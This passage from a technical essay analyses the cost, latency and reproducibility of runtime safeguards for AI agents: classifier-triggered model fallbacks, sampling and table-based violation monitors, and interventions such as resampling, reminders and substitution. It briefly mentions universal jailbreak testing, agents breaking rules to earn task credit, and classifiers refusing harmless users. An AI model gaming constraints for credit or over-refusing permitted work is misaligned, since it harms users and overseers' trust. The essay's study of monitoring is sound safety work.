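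Anthropic's own results weaken this argument, because its cybersecurity safeguard was visible from the start. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguard on any request), although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a short test. Secrecy can also hurt honest customers. If a vendor quietly weakens a model, a company may see more violations and blame its own prompt. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about.

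### Reproducing results when models switch

Even a visible switch makes a test harder to repeat, because the name of the requested model no longer identifies the model that answered. Anthropic's interface therefore includes the name of the model that answered in each response and marks where the switch happened. Inspect, AISI's tool for testing models, also records which model produced each answer.

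The same test can still behave differently on different platforms. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect's fallback option works only through Anthropic's interface. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, or when a tester submits requests in batches, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning. The same flagged request could therefore count as a refusal in one run and as an answer from Opus in another.

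Anthropic's recommended substitutes may also change over time. A company can avoid this by naming a particular substitute, which also lets it measure that model's violation rate before relying on it. But if that model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal.

### When a less capable substitute is good enough

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, is far better for the user than a refusal, which is often the alternative. Falling back to this model also makes cautious classifiers easier to accept, because harmless users flagged by mistake still get some help.

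Benchmark scores show how little the switch costs when it is rare. The Fable 5 scores in this table include any fallback to Opus 4.8:

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

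On Terminal-Bench, the fallback triggered in 20.9% of attempts, over four times the average that Anthropic reported for sessions. Opus 4.8 then handled the rest of each of those attempts. If the other attempts went as well as they would have with Mythos 5, the success rate in the flagged attempts must have been about 18 points lower than with Mythos 5 to produce the overall loss of 3.7 points. The two models differ by only 5.3 points across the full benchmark. Mythos 5 may have an unusually large lead on the flagged tasks, or Opus may do worse when it takes over partway through. Chance could also explain much of the difference.

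A harmless user with a hard task can lose much more when the fallback replaces the model. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. Specialists in the flagged subjects also encounter the fallback most often. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development, and warns users to expect frequent switches even in routine cybersecurity work.

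For a company enforcing its own rules, the right substitute depends on why the first model breaks them. If an agent breaks rules to finish its task, a weaker model might comply more often, as weaker models generally did on *ImpossibleBench*. On SCHEDBench, however, the weaker models usually failed, because satisfying many constraints at once takes skill. An agent could break the delivery rule for either reason. One that delivers package 1 early to earn quick credit might need a substitute that pursues credit less aggressively, while one that loses track of the packages needs a more capable substitute.

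## What each intervention costs in compute and latency

The monitor checks the agent at every step, but interventions add compute only at the steps that trigger them. If three steps of a 30-step delivery run trigger a reminder, the reminders require three extra model calls, while the monitor runs on all 30 steps. If the monitor samples possible continuations, as TRAC does, monitoring can use far more compute than intervening.

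### Watching with a sampling monitor

To sample m continuations of k steps each, the monitor makes about m × k calls to the agent's model, because each imagined action depends on the one before it. If C is the cost of one call and L the cost of labelling one step, the cost of watching per step is:

W = m × k × (C + L) + L

The last L is for labelling the agent's real action. With ten continuations of three actions each, the monitor makes 30 calls to determine whether the system should intervene. The intervention then takes one more call for a reminder, or five more for best-of-five.

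Alamdari and colleagues report that k was three, but not the latency, the number of tokens, the trigger threshold or m. Their public code should contain m and the threshold, but a company would have to measure tokens and latency itself. The only running time in the paper is less than a day for the experiments with parallel requests, which is little help in estimating the delay at each step. If runs averaged 30 steps and m was ten, the monitored runs would have needed about 1.3 million calls. A system that completes 15 calls per second can finish these in a day, whether each call takes one second or twenty.

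Adding rules need not increase the number of model calls. The delivery task has 15 rules and TRAC estimates a risk for each, but it can progress all 15 formulas through the same ten continuations. Sampling separately for each rule would take 450 calls per step. The paper doesn't specify which method the researchers used.

The monitor could make fewer calls by requesting three actions in each one, which cuts 30 calls to ten, although the model might plan differently when it writes several actions at once. The monitor could also stop sampling once the outcome is certain. If the threshold is 0.5 and m is ten, six compliant continuations rule out a trigger, so a step with no risk needs six instead of ten.

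### What each intervention adds

In this table, K is the cost of checking one candidate, A is the share of candidates the checker accepts, and C′ is the cost of one call to the substitute model.

| Intervention | Extra cost on a triggered step | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n resampling | n × (C + K) | The slowest draw and its check, if the draws run in parallel |
| Rejection sampling | (C + K) / A on average | 1 / A draws and checks on average, one after another |
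| Constraint-guided prompting | C, plus the price of the reminder's tokens | One call |
| Model substitution | C′, including a fresh reading of the history | One call to the substitute |

These formulas apply when the system generates an output and then discards it. TRAC's algorithm does this unnecessarily, because the output doesn't affect whether it intervenes. Comparing the estimated risk with the threshold before generating the output would save one call on every triggered step, and a reminder would then add only its own tokens.

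The compute needed for a check, K, can be close to zero or very large. Alamdari and colleagues choose the candidate with the fewest predicted violations, but they don't specify whether the prediction covers only the candidate or also what the agent would do next. If code checks the candidate alone, K is negligible. If the monitor instead samples ten two-action continuations for each of five candidates, a single intervention takes 105 calls.

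A system with a sampling monitor could avoid most of this compute and latency. By the time the monitor triggers, it has already drawn ten continuations, each starting with a possible next action, at the temperature of 0.8 that Alamdari and colleagues use for resampling. If seven of them break the rule, the system could use the first action of one of the other three as the replacement, without drawing or checking anything new.

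The compute and latency of rejection sampling depend on how often the model complies at the moment of risk, rather than on its average compliance rate. In the earlier two-option example, the agent drives back for package 2 on about 38% of draws at temperature 0.8, so the system needs about 2.7 draws on average. At temperature 0.2, it needs more than eight. A limit of N attempts reduces the average to (1 − (1 − A)ᴺ) / A draws, where A is the probability that a draw complies. With N = 5 at the lower temperature, the average is about four draws, but the system often ends without a compliant action.

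Using the average acceptance rate underestimates how many draws rejection sampling needs. If the checker accepts 90% of draws in half of the situations and 10% in the other half, the average acceptance rate is 50%, which would imply an average of two draws per situation. The actual average is 5.6, because the hard situations need ten draws on average.

### Prices and prompt caching

An agent's prompt at each step mostly repeats the prompt from the step before. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the repeated part and charges much less to use it again. According to Anthropic's price page, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Five-minute storage saves money after one reuse, and one-hour storage after two.

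Reading from the cache costs $0.10 per million tokens with Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is 5% of the normal input price, so normal input costs $2. With Claude Opus 5.5, cache reads cost $0.20 and normal input costs $4. The example below assumes that output costs five times as much as input, or $10 for Sonnet and $20 for Opus. That ratio holds for all six Anthropic models listed in eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026), at prices checked in September.

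Suppose the delivery agent uses Sonnet 5.5 and averages 4,000 input tokens per step, and each output is 200 tokens long, including any reasoning. Without caching, a step costs 0.8 cents for input and 0.2 cents for output, or 1 cent in total. Now suppose 3,800 of the input tokens come from the cache and 200 are new. Reading the cached tokens costs 0.04 cents, storing the new ones costs 0.05 cents, and the output still costs 0.2 cents. The total falls to 0.29 cents, more than two thirds of which is for output.

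### A 30-step run

The table gives the cost in cents when 10% of the steps, or three in the run, trigger an intervention. In this estimate, the monitor samples ten continuations of three actions each, code does all the labelling and checking, and the checker accepts a third of the draws on triggered steps. The reminder is 50 tokens long, and the substitute is Opus 5.5 with the full history. For simplicity, every call to Sonnet costs the same as an ordinary step, plus the tokens of any reminder.

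| Part of the run | Model calls | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own steps | 30 | 30 | 8.6 |
| Sampling monitor | 900 | 900 | 259 |
| Best-of-five | 15 | 15 | 4.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 9 | 9 | 2.6 |
| Reminders | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Substitution | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The monitor costs 30 times as much as the agent and 60 times as much as best-of-five, the most expensive intervention in the uncached run. Caching makes both the monitor's and the agent's calls cheaper, so it lowers the total cost but not the ratio between the two.

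Labelling with a language model adds to the cost of watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to eesel AI. If each label takes 500 input and 20 output tokens, labelling the 900 imagined actions and the 30 real ones costs 56 cents, almost twice as much as running the agent without caching. If the labeller reads the full 4,000-token history each time, the cost rises to $3.81.

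Caching doesn't reduce the cost of substitution here, because Opus 5.5 can't use Sonnet's cache and has to read the history at full price. A step by Opus therefore costs twice as much as an ordinary step if caching is off, and seven times as much if it is on. Storing the history for Opus would make sense only if Opus were likely to be called again before the stored copy expired. The substitute that Alamdari and colleagues tested is cheaper, partly because its prompt leaves out the task. With 1,000 tokens of rules and past actions in that prompt, a call to Sonnet costs 0.4 cents.

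With caching, the position of a reminder also affects the cost of a call. TRAC adds the reminder to the newest input, so the model can reuse the cached text before it. If the reminder were at the top of the prompt, the model would have to reprocess everything after it at full price, and the call would cost about 1 cent instead of 0.3 cents.

### Intervening at every step

At these prices, a company could save money by dropping the monitor and intervening at every step. Best-of-five at every step would take 150 calls and cost $1.50 per run without caching, compared with $9.45 for running the agent with the monitor and using best-of-five only on triggered steps. Using Opus 5.5 for the whole run would cost 60 cents, or about 17 cents with caching. A 50-token reminder at every step would add 0.3 cents to the agent's normal bill.

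If g is the share of steps that trigger and X is the cost of the intervention, a monitor saves money over intervening at every step only if:

W < (1 − g) × X − C

The C term accounts for the ordinary output that a system doesn't need to generate first if it always intervenes. For best-of-five with a 10% trigger rate, the monitor would have to use fewer than four calls per step. Looking three steps ahead in only two continuations takes six calls.

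A company could still want the sampling monitor for its earlier warnings. Intervening on every step may also harm the task, as the interruptions did in *The Intervention Paradox*. But these benefits have to justify the monitor's extra computation.

### Replacing samples with a table

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) predicts violations without sampling continuations. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. For example, an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email reaches the violated level.

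They used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from one level to another in a single step. If P is the table of these probabilities, the probability of reaching a violation from level i within h steps is:

risk(i, h) = the entry for "from i to violated" in Pʰ

Pʰ is P multiplied by itself h times. In the combined table for all tasks, an agent at the second level, "mild", has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step and a 46% chance within five steps. The monitor uses a separate table for each type of task. A company can calculate all these values in advance, so the monitor only has to look up the current level.

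Dhodapkar and Pishori report that their monitor's whole check takes less than 0.001 milliseconds. A language-model judge took 588 milliseconds per step, or 646 when it also received the three most recent actions. They describe the monitor as more than 60,000 times faster.

This comparison seems to leave out the time the monitor needs to classify a proposed action before it can look up the risk. Fixed rules classify 85% of steps, but a language model handles the other 15%. If each of those calls takes as long as the judge's 588 milliseconds, the average delay is 0.15 × 588, or about 88 milliseconds per step, which makes the monitor about seven times faster than judging every step. The stated speed probably covers only steps that the rules can classify or that somebody has classified in advance.

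Even the slower figure is small compared with sampling. Over 30 steps, the language model would add about 2.6 seconds. If Haiku 4.5 did the classification and read 4,000 tokens each time, it would cost about 1.8 cents per run, compared with $9 for the sampling monitor. Code settles 85% of cases, so the company pays for a model only on the rest. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that Pro2Guard, another monitor of this general kind, takes 5 to 28 milliseconds.

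The table requires recorded runs, and accuracy levelled off after roughly 200. Those runs would cost $60 at the uncached price in the example, plus the work of labelling them. The sampling monitor would cost more than $60 after seven runs.

It is less clear how well the table predicts violations. On 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 94.7% of the runs with a violation and 11.8% of those without one, but the type of task may explain almost all of this. Of the 357 runs in the full collection, 200 involved handling data or communicating with other people, and 180 of these contained a violation. Only six of the other 157 runs, which involved system administration and debugging, contained one. Flagging every data or communication task at the start, without a monitor, would catch 97% of the violating runs and wrongly flag 12% of the safe ones.

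The researchers also labelled violations with the same kind of rules that the monitor uses. If the agent sends an email after reading confidential data, the email counts as a violation even if the agent removed everything confidential from it. The study therefore doesn't establish that a table that takes little compute can be used to separate safe emails from unsafe ones, and it doesn't test what happens when the system intervenes.

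A company can check the rule about package 2 with ContrAgent's method, which checks each proposed action and needs no samples or table. Each check takes one label and one update of the residual formula. If code supplies the label, the check adds almost no compute or latency.

### How long each step takes

Running calls in parallel reduces waiting time but not the bill. Suppose each call takes three seconds. The sampling monitor can run its ten continuations in parallel, but the three actions within each must run in sequence, so it adds about nine seconds to every step. A 30-step run then takes about six minutes instead of a minute and a half. The system could save three seconds per step by generating the agent's output while the monitor is working.

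Best-of-five in parallel takes as long as its slowest draw. If each call takes two seconds plus an exponentially distributed delay that averages one second, the expected time for the slowest of n calls is:

2 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) seconds

Best-of-n sampling takes 4.3 seconds for five parallel draws and 4.9 seconds for ten. Rejection sampling with a one-third acceptance rate needs an average of three draws in a row, which takes nine seconds. It therefore uses fewer tokens than best-of-five but makes the user wait about twice as long. A company could compromise by drawing two outputs at a time and stopping as soon as one passes. Adding a reminder to the prompt takes three seconds, as does using a substitute model that is as fast as the original.

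*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures waiting time in tokens instead of seconds. The user sees the text with a delay of 40 tokens, and a guard model checks it for harmful content every 20 tokens during generation. If the guard model finds any, the system removes the last 40 tokens and generates them again, up to five times. The user waits for the first 40 tokens and another 40 after each intervention.

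They tested this on a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, using Qwen2.5-7B. The violation rate here is the share of answers that a separate classifier rated harmful:

| Action after a harmful passage | Harmful answers | Average wait in tokens | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the passage again | 10.1% | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Have the model criticise its mistake, then continue | 4.5% | 57.1 | 56.0 |

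Self-criticism uses extra tokens to write the criticism, but its average wait was shorter than that of simple resampling because it needed fewer interventions. Subtracting the first 40 tokens and dividing the rest by 40 gives about 0.65 interventions per answer for simple resampling and 0.43 for self-criticism. A longer prompt can therefore save time if it makes compliance more likely. But the measure omits the guard model's running time, so the token counts understate the real wait.

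A variant that intervened only once and then stopped checking reduced the average wait to about 40 tokens, because the system could show the rest of the answer immediately. In the full version, longer buffers reduced harmful answers more than extra retries did. With a 20-token buffer, extra retries stopped helping once the rate of harmful answers fell to about 4.5%, probably because some passages were already heading toward harmful content before those 20 tokens.

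CARE restores the model's internal state from before the harmful passage, so it is not a black-box intervention. A company that uses the model through an API can monitor an answer as it arrives and cancel it, but must then request a new answer from the beginning. To keep rejected text from the user, the company has to hold back the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the user would wait for 200 tokens to be generated on the first attempt and another 200 on each full retry.

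Cancelling early still saves some money if the provider charges only for tokens already generated. In the example with Sonnet 5.5, stopping after 50 of the 200 tokens saves 0.15 cents. That is 15% of the cost of an uncached call but about half the cost of a cached one, where output makes up most of the bill. Early rejection suits rules that a few words can break, such as a ban on naming competitors. It doesn't help with a minimum length or a required closing sentence, because the system can check those only when the answer is complete.

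### Measured costs of parallel sampling

The formula for best-of-n assumes that an intervention leaves the length of the run unchanged. Bhandari and colleagues' experiment shows how wrong this can be. Selecting among several actions at every step made runs 40% to 50% shorter, which offset part of the cost of the extra candidates. This table gives the average number of steps and output tokens per attempt with Kimi-K3 as the selector:

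| Agent and number of candidates | Steps | Agent's tokens | Selector's tokens | Total compared with one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon: 1 | 69.5 | 72,000 | none | 1.0 |
| K2-Horizon: 4 | 41.0 | 196,000 | 67,000 | 3.6 |
| K2-Horizon: 8 | 33.9 | 334,000 | 69,000 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.6: 1 | 64.9 | 50,000 | none | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6: 4 | 40.5 | 171,000 | 89,000 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6: 8 | 34.0 | 310,000 | 98,000 | 8.2 |

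With four candidates, K2-Horizon used 4.6 times as many tokens per step as with one, but only 2.7 times as many per attempt. Including the selector's tokens raised the per-attempt total to 3.6 times. The totals were somewhat higher with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the selector, reaching 8.7 times for Qwen3.6 with eight candidates.

These totals include only output tokens. The agent's model must also process the history for every candidate, and the selector must process the history and all the candidates. With good caching this adds little, but without it, input could make up most of the bill. A token from the selector may also cost more than one from the agent, because the selectors were the stronger models.

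The researchers didn't measure running time, which they say depends on how the computing infrastructure is set up. But more attempts reached the eight-hour limit with eight candidates than with one. The share rose from 0% to 1.5% for K2-Horizon and from 2.0% to 4.4% for Qwen3.6. On some long tasks, taking fewer steps evidently didn't make up for each step being slower.

Generating more candidates wasn't always worth the money. Two candidates gave results very similar to one. With Kimi-K3 as the selector, going from four to eight increased K2-Horizon's token use by about half, while K2-Horizon's success rate across both selectors fell slightly. Kimi-K3 completes about 88% of the same tasks by itself, although in different agent software. A company that can afford to call such a model at every step may do better by using it as the agent.

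### Cost per violation avoided

A cheap intervention is a poor choice if it rarely works. If b is the share of triggered steps that would have broken a rule without the intervention, and s is the share that still do so afterwards, the added cost per violation avoided is:

(W / g + X) / (b − s)

Dividing W by g spreads the cost of watching all steps over those that trigger. Suppose that b is two thirds and s is one third for every intervention, so that the three triggers in a 30-step run avoid one violation. These rates are assumptions chosen to keep the comparison simple, not measurements, and so is the assumption that all three monitors trigger equally often and equally accurately. With the prices from the uncached example, the cost of avoiding one violation is:

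| Intervention | Sampling monitor | Table, with Haiku 4.5 on 15% of steps | Code check of each proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-five | $9.15 | $0.17 | $0.15 |
| Rejection sampling | $9.09 | $0.11 | $0.09 |
| Reminder | $9.03 | $0.05 | $0.03 |
| Substitution by Opus 5.5 | $9.06 | $0.08 | $0.06 |

With the sampling monitor, all the interventions use almost the same amount of compute, so a company should choose whichever works best. With the code check, a reminder uses a fifth as much compute as best-of-five. With the table, it uses a little under a third as much.

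The sampling monitor costs much more per violation avoided when violations are rare. If only 1% of steps trigger an intervention and the other assumptions stay the same, it costs about $90 per violation avoided. The code check still costs 3 to 15 cents, because almost all of its cost comes from the interventions.

The intervention with the lowest cost per violation avoided may still leave too many violations. Suppose that, with the code check, best-of-five avoids one violation for every three triggers and a reminder avoids one for every ten. The reminder then costs 10 cents per violation avoided and best-of-five costs 15, but over 100 triggers the reminder avoids ten violations and best-of-five avoids about 33. Avoiding the additional 23 violations costs about 17 cents each. If a wrong refund costs the company $5 to correct, best-of-five is the better choice.

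The formula also needs adjusting when an intervention changes the length of the run. If a substitute puts package 1 back on the truck and the agent has to unload it again, the run has at least two extra steps. With the sampling monitor, each extra step costs 31 cents, far more than the call that caused it. Tests should compare the total cost of whole runs with and without the intervention, rather than just adding up the cost of calls on triggered steps.
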